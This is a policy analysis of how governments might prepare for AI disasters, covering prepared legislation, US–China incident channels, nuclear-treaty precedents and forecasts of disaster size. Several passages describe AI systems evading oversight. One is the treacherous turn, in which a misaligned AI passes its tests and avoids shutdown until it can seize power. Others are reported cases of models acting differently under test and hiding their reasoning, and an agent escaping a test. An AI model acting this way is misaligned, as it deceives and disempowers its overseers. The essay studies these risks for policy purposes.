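Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, one exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Part of that concern was about electricity, water and land, and voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters want better emergency plans.

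The new Democratic majorities can choose which bills reach the floor but cannot enact laws alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill, an override would take two-thirds of those voting in each house, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A prepared bill with sponsors from only one party would therefore be unlikely to become law.

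All the bills of 2026 will also lapse when the old Congress ends and will have to be reintroduced. Obernolte hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If he fails, the texts will remain useful as drafts, but the committee work will start over. Some people who know the subject will have better positions. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, has won a seat in the House. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia's own safety bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Fiefia has since won a seat in that Senate and plans to bring the bill back.

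House members from both parties have also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus intends to use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out what happened and advise Congress. It could also be a good place to keep bills drafted in advance. Committee chairs may not welcome that, since some incoming chairs were already lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions.

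### The case for drafting in advance

Legislators who have no draft when a disaster happens must write definitions, choose an agency and set penalties while constituents demand action. They will make mistakes, or take whatever text a company, an agency or an advocacy group hands them. Congress had draft text in 2001, but almost all of it came from people who wanted more surveillance. If several competing drafts had been public for a year, legislators would at least have known the objections.

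Prepared bills are also useful when the immediate response to a mid-scale disaster goes fairly well. In the hypothetical hospital case, scheduling would be restored within a week or so, and most people would then lose interest. Two governors and some angry doctors might keep attention on the issue for a month. A committee that needed three months to define "AI agent" would be too late, but one that already had a tested draft on manual fallbacks could hold a hearing while patients were still waiting for their operations.

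Drafting bills is cheap compared with the other parts of response capacity. A few lawyers and technical experts could keep half a dozen bills up to date for less than the cost of one well-staffed response team. Even if disasters rarely create a chance to pass new laws, the drafts may be useful in ordinary times, as they were in California, where SB 53 passed a year after the governor vetoed a more ambitious bill by the same author.

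### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that a disaster will create the opening that advocates expect. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he compares these advocates to the French defence establishment of the 1930s. German aggression alarmed French planners, but they responded by finishing the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications suited to the previous war. German forces went around the line in 1940.

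He gives several reasons why a warning may never come or may be missed. Safeguards could prevent most small harms, so the first serious misuse might come from a determined group and be enormous. Near misses rarely make national news. Job losses may build up too gradually for any one month to be shocking. Investigators may not discover that AI was involved until the public has lost interest. A cyberattack planned with AI looks much like any other, so legislators might tighten rules on firewalls rather than on AI models.

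The events of 2026 are partial evidence against his view. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and did modest damage, yet it made headlines for weeks and helped make AI an election issue. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 is an older counterexample. It released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. The federal regulator overhauled operator training and emergency planning, and by December the industry had founded an institute to inspect its own plants.

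The events of 2026 support Leicht's point about discovering a disaster's cause more than they may seem to. People knew within days who was behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI recognised its own agents and said so. If it had not, Congress would have been discussing an ordinary breach. Leicht wants far more investment in tracing harms to AI. This seems right whatever one thinks of prepared bills, because a draft law on AI is no use after a disaster that nobody connects with AI.

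Leicht also argues that the first big shock will matter most, because afterwards parties have taken positions and laws have been passed. If that shock is a deepfake that causes a stock market panic, the resulting law will be about deepfakes. The evidence for this argument is mixed. The disclosures in September and October prompted new letters, hearings and proposals after the first round in July, so there was more than one chance to get attention. But positions on state laws were entrenched before the first of these incidents, and none of the later ones changed them.

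### Laws that fit the last incident

Several proposals now before Congress focus on AI agents that hack. Crowell & Moring lists two bills that would let people sue when an AI agent breaks into a system, and another that would have NIST write security standards for agents. These bills address a real problem, but they would help little if the next disaster were a pathogen, and they would probably not cover hospital agents that cancel operations without breaking into anything.

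Drafting a bill before an incident is a partial defence, because the text can't be modelled on that incident. But the drafters will have had some other danger in mind. The main definition of catastrophe in California's SB 53, for instance, leaves out a faulty update that kills people. A broader text would avoid this gap but give officials the kind of open-ended authority that caused trouble after 2001. Drafters can reduce this trade-off, though not remove it, by writing separate modules for misuse, malfunction and loss of control, with powers that fit each, so that legislators can pass the one they need. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend the same modular design for the draft treaties they want governments to keep ready.

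A shock may also produce a law that speeds up development instead of restraining it. *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that Congress put large sums into education and research less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Americans had concluded that they had to go faster. If an AI agent built in China crippled American hospitals, many legislators would draw the same conclusion, and a bill that slowed American developers would be harder to pass than before.

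Some sceptics go further. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says the idea that a big enough shock would make the world function properly "seems to us like a fantasy". *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study of people who doubt that AI is an extreme risk. Their estimate of the danger would rise only from 0.10% to 0.25% after AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or caused over $10 billion in damage. This account of the study is second-hand. The figures also concern beliefs about catastrophe, and a legislator who thinks human extinction very unlikely can still vote for a law to prevent another $10 billion loss.

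The period after a disaster could also be a bad time to pass laws. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a severe pandemic caused with AI's help could leave governments too busy to regulate AI, while development continued at much the same pace. A mid-scale disaster might have a smaller version of this effect, since the officials best able to explain a draft bill to legislators would be working long hours on the response.

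### A plan for the day after

One reply to the sceptics is that people can act before a disaster happens. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an event serves as a warning only to people who already understand what it would mean, so advocates should explain the danger now, with the evidence they have. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that almost nobody is working on how to respond to a warning shot, and that preparation matters most for ambiguous events.

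Contributors to LessWrong have proposed a playbook for the aftermath of an AI disaster. It would assign tasks for the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month: who writes the public explanation, who briefs officials, which measure to ask for, which bad ideas to answer in advance, and whom to contact abroad. They reason that people tend to keep believing the first plausible account of a crisis. Advocates also want to show that an incident reflects a general danger before a company can present it as one faulty product.

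The idea is sensible, but the Hugging Face attack shows a weakness in the timetable. Seventy-two hours after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI had not yet linked it to its own tests. Anyone who had followed the playbook from the first announcement would have finished explaining the incident before learning the most important fact about it. A better rule would be to say at first only what is true regardless of the cause, and to start the timetable for legislative requests once investigators have identified the system involved.

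Developers have also rehearsed how to educate Congress after a serious incident, and they have more lobbyists than safety advocates do. This is another reason to publish bills in advance, since legislators can then compare a company's suggestions with a text written before the incident.

### What a prepared bill needs besides text

A bill first needs sponsors, at least one from each party and ideally on the committees that would handle it, and somebody has to replace them when they leave or lose influence. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, so an ally on only one of them would not be enough. The sponsors should also have settled the most divisive question, which for American AI bills is what happens to state law, or have two worked-out versions ready.

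The bill needs a cost estimate from a neutral source, or the only figures in the debate will come from interested parties. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Requiring hospitals to keep staff who can schedule operations by hand would have a visible annual cost, and its benefits would be easy to doubt in any year without a failure. Sponsors should know that cost, and who would pay it, before the disaster.

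Drafters should test a bill's definitions on real and invented cases. They could take the incidents of 2026, add the hospital case and a laboratory accident, and ask whether the bill applies to each, on what day it would apply, and who would have to do what. This would have exposed the gaps that leave the Hugging Face attack outside SB 53 and perhaps outside H.R. 9917. It would also have exposed a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The four vendors in the hospital case would probably fall outside that act, even though they hold the contracts with the hospitals. A group of lawyers and engineers could do this in an afternoon and repeat it after each new incident.

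Finally, the bill should have an expiry or review date. Expiry protects the public better when a law gives officials coercive powers, because supporters then have to win a new vote. A review is safer for duties such as incident reporting, which Congress might otherwise let lapse through inattention. Either date should come soon, perhaps after two years, since the models will have changed by then. The bill should also require the government to publish how officials have used the law. Congress had several chances to reconsider the PATRIOT Act's business-records power before 2013, but most Americans could not take part in that debate because they did not know how the government was using the power.

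## What can governments do together when an AI disaster crosses borders?

Governments can warn each other, share evidence and lend experts when an AI disaster crosses a border, but almost no agreements require them to. The United States and China said in September 2026 that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, and several countries' AI institutes have tested models together. A country outside these arrangements would depend mostly on other governments' willingness to help.

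### When the developer is abroad

If the hospitals in the hypothetical scheduling case were in Chile, which hosts no frontier developer, they could still turn the agents off and work on paper. But the developer's logs, engineers and servers are in California, so Chilean officials would have to ask someone abroad to find the fault or roll the model back.

| Whom Chile could ask | For what | What obliges them to help |
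|---|---|---|
| The hospitals' vendors | An earlier version of the agents, and their records | Their contracts |
| The developer | The cause, the logs and a rollback | Probably nothing, unless a contract covers it |
| The US government | Pressure on the developer, and whatever it knows | No agreement specific to AI |
| American police | An order to preserve data | The Budapest Convention, if there may have been a crime |
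| Other countries' AI institutes | Advice on how the model behaves | Nothing |

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001), which Chile and the United States have both joined, is probably the most useful existing treaty. Each member has a contact point available around the clock, and one member can ask another to have computer data preserved for at least 60 days. That would keep the developer from deleting its logs, although getting copies can take months. But the convention is for criminal investigations, and a bad update is probably not a crime.

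A small country like Chile has little leverage over a developer, because losing the Chilean market would not hurt the developer much. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that "middle powers" such as Canada, India and the Netherlands have more influence than they may think, because they can offer neutral venues, hold swing votes and control parts of the supply chain. This could help them negotiate after a disaster, but not on the first night. Chile would do better to act beforehand, by refusing to buy AI agents for public hospitals unless the contract guarantees prompt notice, access to logs and a rollback on request.

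### The US–China channel

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at their summit that week. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not include chip export controls.

The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" on 25 September, along with a dialogue on risks and benefits whose next exchange would take place "by" November. China's State Council used nearly the same words a day later, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" and "in" November instead of "by". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House had said the leaders agreed to use the term "SI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for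 AI incidents* (2026).

These differences are small, but the texts contain little else to compare. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not given a starting date or specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and he also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

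The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

Chinese officials involved in the talks told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and they hoped to discuss specifics in November. Its article, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (华尔街见闻), lists what negotiators would have to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report.

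In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, American experts suggest what might trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge proposes using it when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher bar of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's.

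Triolo also points out that both governments would first need to make their own developers report serious incidents. No US federal law requires this, so an American official could have a working line to Beijing but no incident reports to share.

Another weakness of the channel is its tie to trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and its first session took place under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It helps that these officials already meet regularly, but a trade dispute could interrupt the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November and that the trade truce faces a deadline in January.

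China has declined to use such lines before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused a call from the US defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart. At the September summit, however, the two countries promised faster work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Even if the AI channel works perfectly, it connects only the US and China, so Chile would hear of a warning only if one of them chose to pass it on.

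### Cooperation between AI institutes

Ten governments, including those of Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China and Chile were not among the founders. Members have run joint tests of models and compared methods. In late 2025 the network took a new name that reflects its work on measurement, evaluation and science, but it has no published role in emergencies.

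Wilkinson and colleagues want to write crisis response into the institutes' mandates, fund it, and place staff closer to political decision-makers. They also want the network to host cross-border teams of technical experts, like those the World Health Organization (WHO) convenes during outbreaks. They suggest starting with allies that already share intelligence.

The institutes are the obvious candidates, since few other public bodies employ people who know the models. But they can lose access to those models. In 2026 the Trump administration cut off the British institute's access to frontier models for a time, even though Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners and its institute is one of the best known in the field. A mandate from the British Parliament would not have restored access, because Washington made the decision. Any agreement on crisis teams should state that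 access continues, or widens, during an emergency, and should name the American official who can approve it at night.

### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

The nearest precedent for an international agreement on AI emergencies is a pair of nuclear treaties from 1986. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, and Soviet authorities announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Government experts drafted both treaties in Vienna in about four weeks that summer, and member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted them on 26 September.

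The Convention on Early Notification applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then answer follow-up questions and supply further details as they become available, including the known or assumed cause, the likely course of events and the protective measures taken. Every party names a contact point, and the IAEA's own is open at all hours.

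Under the Convention on Assistance, a country can ask for help whether or not the accident began on its territory. The country it asks must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Parties tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send. The country receiving help normally directs the work on its territory, and helpers must protect any confidential information they come across.

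Several things made fast agreement possible. The fallout reached countries on both sides of the Cold War, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had reason to repair his government's reputation, publicly called for an early-warning system in May. The drafters could also build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The treaties also required little of governments. Neither set safety standards for reactors, and a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants took until 1994.

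A similar AI treaty could require governments to warn affected countries, keep a contact point open, answer questions and list the experts they could lend. Most of this would be cheap, and Chile would gain a right to information.

But the nuclear treaty has an advantage that an AI treaty would lack, because other countries can detect radiation even if the responsible government stays silent. Even then, the system can fail. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no country admitted to an accident. Masson and colleagues (2019), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, but Russia denied responsibility. (The levels measured in Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone.) With AI agents, the affected country may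 detect nothing, as Australia detected nothing before OpenAI's email.

### Drafting the agreement first

Wilkinson and colleagues propose drafting such treaties before a crisis. Governments would agree on the scope, main duties and wording now, then sign the treaty and bring it into force later. The draft would be modular and rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments were willing to adopt it.

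The Kigali Amendment shows that an old draft can save time, but it amended a treaty that nearly every country had joined and that already had a fund to help poorer countries comply. AI has no equivalent treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues would also postpone questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty, because governments can more easily support a draft that does not commit them yet. Postponing these questions is probably the only way to get a draft, but the most divisive ones may then stay unsettled, as with the FRONTIER Act. A notification treaty is a better candidate than a treaty on shutdowns because it leaves fewer such questions open.

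Some steps would not need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The UN's technology office could write a protocol for incidents that cross borders.

The study also recommends agreeing on "red lines", meaning unacceptable risks that would trigger a protocol, such as AI-enabled design of biological weapons. It is difficult to decide when somebody has crossed one. Officials in the European tabletop exercises spent time debating whether they were in a crisis, and diplomats from rival countries would probably take longer. It would help to define the lines by events that outsiders can observe. For example, it is easier to confirm that an agent has entered another country's government systems than that a developer has lost control.

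Finally, Wilkinson and colleagues want back-channels, private lines between decision-makers like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. They accept that open multilateral talks are too slow for an emergency, but think these talks can establish the shared vocabulary that private calls need. This seems right, because American and Chinese officials who haven't already agreed on what "serious" means will spend the call settling that instead of dealing with the emergency.

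### Borrowing from disaster relief

Another proposal is to copy the way humanitarian agencies divide up their work. After disappointing responses to the crisis in Darfur and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the UN and its partners created the cluster system in 2005. Each cluster covers one kind of need and has a lead agency known in advance. WHO leads on health, for example, and the World Food Programme on emergency telecommunications. The lead is also the provider of last resort, which means it must try to fill any gap that nobody else fills, as far as money and access allow.

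This approach could appeal to a country like Chile because much of it already exists. If failed AI agents closed hospitals and cut phone lines, the health and telecommunications clusters could help without knowing the cause. But there is no lead organization for diagnosing the AI system and dealing with its developer. The network of institutes could take on that role, although it would have to serve countries outside its membership.

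Clusters normally work with the affected government's consent, often depend on donors, and were built for emergencies that last weeks or months. They would suit the aftermath of an AI disaster better than its first hours.

### Secrecy and disputed blame

Developers and governments will not share everything about a model, even in a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights or training processes, and American companies guard theirs too. A warning can be useful without either. A country under threat mostly wants to know which systems an agent has reached, when, through which accounts and addresses, how to recognise it, and whether it is still running. Under the nuclear convention, countries similarly report the state of the release but not the design of the reactor.

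Attribution is harder, because long after the danger has passed, governments may still disagree about who was responsible. The Chatham House study recommends joint investigations and joint public statements, as when Britain and the EU together blamed Russia for cyberattacks in 2024. Such statements can unite allies, but they are unlikely to persuade the country accused. The study also suggests shared forensic laboratories in countries that both sides trust, which might have a better chance of persuading it if the developer handed over its logs. A duty to warn should not depend on knowing who was at fault. The Early Notification Convention already allows for this by accepting an "assumed" cause.

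The most dangerous case is one in which a government truthfully reports an accident and the other side takes it for an attack. Suppose an American agent escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese power company. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe Washington's explanation, knowing that a real attacker would say the same thing. Washington would have the same doubts if a Chinese agent damaged an American company. On 20 November, ten days after describing the new channel, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, so there would at least be a person to receive the other side's explanation.

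In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk a war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. A similar agreement on AI could require the government that gives the warning to stop the AI agent or help the other side remove it.

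Giving the victim an accurate list of compromised machines and stolen passwords would also make the warning more believable. An attacker might well claim that an intrusion was an accident, but would be reluctant to hand over such a list, which the victim can check without trusting the sender. The list would be weaker evidence if it arrived after the victim had found the intruder, so the sender has a reason to report before it fully understands what happened.

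Even a believable warning has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway and thought it might be a missile. Officials activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crews.

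## Will AI disasters come in all sizes, or be mostly small or total?

Misuse and malfunction will probably cause AI disasters of many sizes, as the continuous view holds. Loss of control is harder to judge, because the main argument for the bimodal view is that a dangerous system would stay hidden until it could win. There has been no clear mid-scale AI disaster yet, so the evidence is indirect: arguments about how harm spreads, records of other kinds of disaster, and forecasts.

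### Why disasters might come in all sizes

The damage from a faulty AI system depends partly on how many people rely on it. In the invented hospital case, the same bad update would have disrupted a single clinic if only that clinic used the model, and the whole country if every hospital did. Misuse scales similarly, since a criminal with a better model can attack more targets. Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, argues that catastrophic harm becomes more likely as AI grows more sophisticated and widespread. None of this is a reason to expect a gap between small disasters and total ones.

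Insurers have started to worry about the same pattern. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses grow. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2026 developers faced a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits. The paper warns that if little effort goes into controlling the extreme risks, losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed, meaning a few rare, enormous events would account for most of the expected cost.

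Many other kinds of loss are heavy-tailed. Aaron Clauset (2018) found that the larger wars between states from 1823 to 2003 fit a power law, with each tenfold increase in battle deaths leaving about 30% as many wars. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2020) found that deaths in 72 major epidemics were also extremely heavy-tailed. These records don't show that AI disasters will follow the same pattern, but a fault or attack that spreads through connected systems resembles an epidemic in some ways.

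The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control over AI to emerge "gradually rather than instantaneously", as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which AI-driven harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption interact and weaken society until a modest shock causes it to collapse. The paper contrasts this with the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which one abrupt event does all the damage.

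Kasirzadeh's hypothesis supports only part of the continuous view. It predicts many problems before a total disaster, but much of the trouble might be too slow or diffuse to count as a disaster. It also means the sizes of successive disasters may not be independent, because a society that has just been through two bad ones may not recover from a third that it could once have handled.

### Why they might be mostly small or total

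Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, gave the best-known version of the argument that AI disasters will be mostly small or total in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" with a dangerously capable system, because a failure at that level would leave nobody to try again. In this view, failures below that level may be common, but they come from systems too weak to do much harm.

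In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why an AI system might cause a total disaster without first causing a medium-sized one. He called this the treacherous turn. Suppose a system has a goal that conflicts with what people want. Whatever the goal is, the system will achieve less of it if somebody shuts it down, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down. A failed attempt to seize power would probably lead to a shutdown, so while the system is weak, its best strategy is to cooperate and pass its tests. It acts only when it expects to succeed, so people see either nothing wrong or a takeover, in which AI permanently takes control from humanity.

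If safeguards prevented most small harms, as Leicht says they could, the gap would widen further. The LessWrong post *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* accepts that strict rules on cybersecurity and model releases might have this effect, but it doesn't expect rules that strict, so it predicts that severity will rise gradually.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems could behave as Bostrom describes. Findings collected by the Institute for Security and Technology include cases of models changing their behaviour when they detect a test, and of models concealing their reasoning. The institute treats these as early signs of a gradual problem, but one would also expect them before a sudden one.

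The argument depends on the system judging its own chances well. Leaders who start wars also hide their plans and wait for a good moment, yet they often misjudge, and wars come in all sizes. A moderately capable AI system could make the same mistake and cause great damage before it lost. It might also attack knowing its odds were poor, if it expected its developer to replace it with a newer model in a few months. There will also be many systems, and the least cautious might act long before the most capable one was ready. Yudkowsky's side can plausibly reply that a sufficiently capable system would not make such errors, but that leaves a gap between small and total disasters only if no less capable system tries first.

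AI systems could fail abruptly and still cause disasters of many sizes. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system with a setting that fluctuates at random near a critical threshold. When the setting crosses the threshold, the system jumps to a new state. Under some conditions, the damage from these jumps follows a heavy-tailed distribution. This result is mathematical and uses no data on real disasters.

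### A calculation from old forecasts

The following calculation is illustrative and uses forecasts from 2022, so it is not a prediction. It shows how much the two views can differ on mid-scale disasters while agreeing on the worst ones.

The forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent several months estimating the chances of global disasters. About half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were "superforecasters" with good records on short-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by then.

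There are about 8 billion people, so these two outcomes are 800 million deaths and 8 billion deaths. The second is ten times as large and a quarter as likely. If a power law connects them, every tenfold increase in deaths divides the expected number of disasters by four. The exponent is the base-10 logarithm of four, or about 0.6:

expected number of disasters with at least *x* deaths = 0.12 × (800 million ÷ *x*)^0.6

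The same rule can be run downwards, multiplying by four at each step.

| Deaths, at least | Expected disasters by 2100, power law | Expected disasters by 2100, strict bimodal view |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 800 million | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 80 million | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 8 million | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| 800,000 | 7.7 | 0.12 |
| 80,000 | 31 | 0.12 |
| 8,000 | 123 | 0.12 |

The last column assumes that nothing happens between 8,000 and 800 million deaths, so the number never rises above 0.12. Someone who holds the continuous view and someone who holds the bimodal view could therefore give the tournament identical answers and still differ a thousandfold about disasters that kill at least 8,000 people. On the power law, there would be about three of these every two years. (Treating a 12% chance as 0.12 expected disasters is a simplification. Converting the percentages properly, on the assumption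 that disasters strike independently, raises the total to about 166.)

### Why the calculation is weak

The two medians need not match any one forecaster's beliefs. Suppose one forecaster gives a 12% chance of the lesser catastrophe and a 0.6% chance of extinction, a second gives 4% and 3%, and a third gives 30% and 15%. The medians are 12% and 3%, as in the tournament, but none of the three thinks extinction is a quarter as likely as the lesser catastrophe. Extending each forecaster's own answers down to 8,000 deaths gives about 384,000 disasters for the first, 0.2 for the second and ten for the third.

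Real forecasters disagree at least this much. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project with 22 participants, in which the group most concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports that forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a median 50% chance that an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill almost everyone. A quarter of the answers were 15% or lower, and another quarter were 87.5% or higher. The median describes neither group well, since the high answers fit the bimodal view and the low ones fit the continuous view.

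A curve through two points also fits them perfectly even if it is wrong elsewhere, and extending it over five tenfold steps magnifies any error. Applying the same method to the tournament's forecasts for catastrophes from any cause produces an impossible result. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the experts' medians as 20% for a catastrophe and 6% for extinction. Those figures imply 82 disasters with at least 8,000 deaths from all causes, fewer than the 123 from AI alone. Part of the explanation may be that the all-cause figures include forecasts by experts from other fields.

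The power law looks even less plausible for smaller disasters. Extended down to 50 deaths, it implies about 2,600 AI disasters by 2100, or 33 a year if they are evenly spread. At that rate, more than a hundred would have happened by now, yet forecasters in 2026 were still trying to predict the first. The law could fit this record only if most of the risk came much later in the century.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the power law's shape. It graded the severity of mistakes by 21 language models and compared several mathematical curves. For 17 of the models, severe errors were more common than a simple exponential curve would predict, which is some support for heavy tails. But a clean power law was not the best fit for any of them. The most common best fit was a curve that falls more steeply as severity increases. If disasters follow a curve like that, a slope measured among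 the very largest will be too steep for the middle, and the calculation will produce too many mid-scale disasters. (Wrong answers from a chatbot are a long way from disasters, so this is only a caution about extrapolating.)

The forecasts may also be unreliable. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters should be less affected, but nobody had tested how much less. About half the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

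The superforecasters' medians were much lower than the experts', at about 2.1% for an AI catastrophe and 0.4% for extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so their short-term record doesn't settle who is right.

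### What newer forecasts imply

More recent forecasts include a question about smaller disasters, so they require less extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

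Fifty deaths is close to California's threshold for a catastrophe, so this is the most direct forecast available of at least one disaster near the lower end of mid-scale. It is imperfect because an AI-caused plane crash could kill 50 people without overwhelming any hospital.

The same experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Their median estimate was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 5% and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at most tasks by 2030.

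A power law through the forecasts for 50 deaths and 800 million deaths has an exponent of about 0.3 for slow progress and 0.2 for rapid progress, well below the tournament's 0.6. This assumes that events are independent, so a 62% chance of at least one event is roughly one expected event. The expected number of disasters with at least 8,000 deaths between now and 2050 is then about 0.2 to 0.4, compared with nearly 40 under the tournament's power law.

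This result complicates the choice between the two views, because a smooth curve with no gap can still produce very few mid-scale disasters if it is nearly flat. On these numbers, each tenfold increase in size reduces the number of disasters by only about a third to a half, so an event that began to go badly would have a worryingly high chance of becoming enormous. One weakness of the estimate is that a 62% chance of at least one event is also compatible with an average much higher than one. There could be a 38% chance of no events, but dozens if the world turns out to be dangerous.

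A different survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to the continuous view. In late 2025, it asked 272 experts to consider 24 risks over the next five years and, for each one, divide 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts gave substantial weight to the middle levels as well as to the top one. The fourth level, "severe", runs up to a million deaths, so it covers most of what this reference calls mid-scale.

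The published averages show some weight on the middle levels of harm, so at least some experts must have expected medium-sized harm. If half the experts had expected only trivial harm and the other half only catastrophe, the middle levels would have been empty even after averaging.

The probability experts gave to the top level is harder to interpret. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities if governments and companies add no new safeguards. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, that level starts at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and experts were asked to choose the highest level that any type of harm reached. A country can recover from a $100 billion loss, so some of these "catastrophes" would be mid-scale disasters. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

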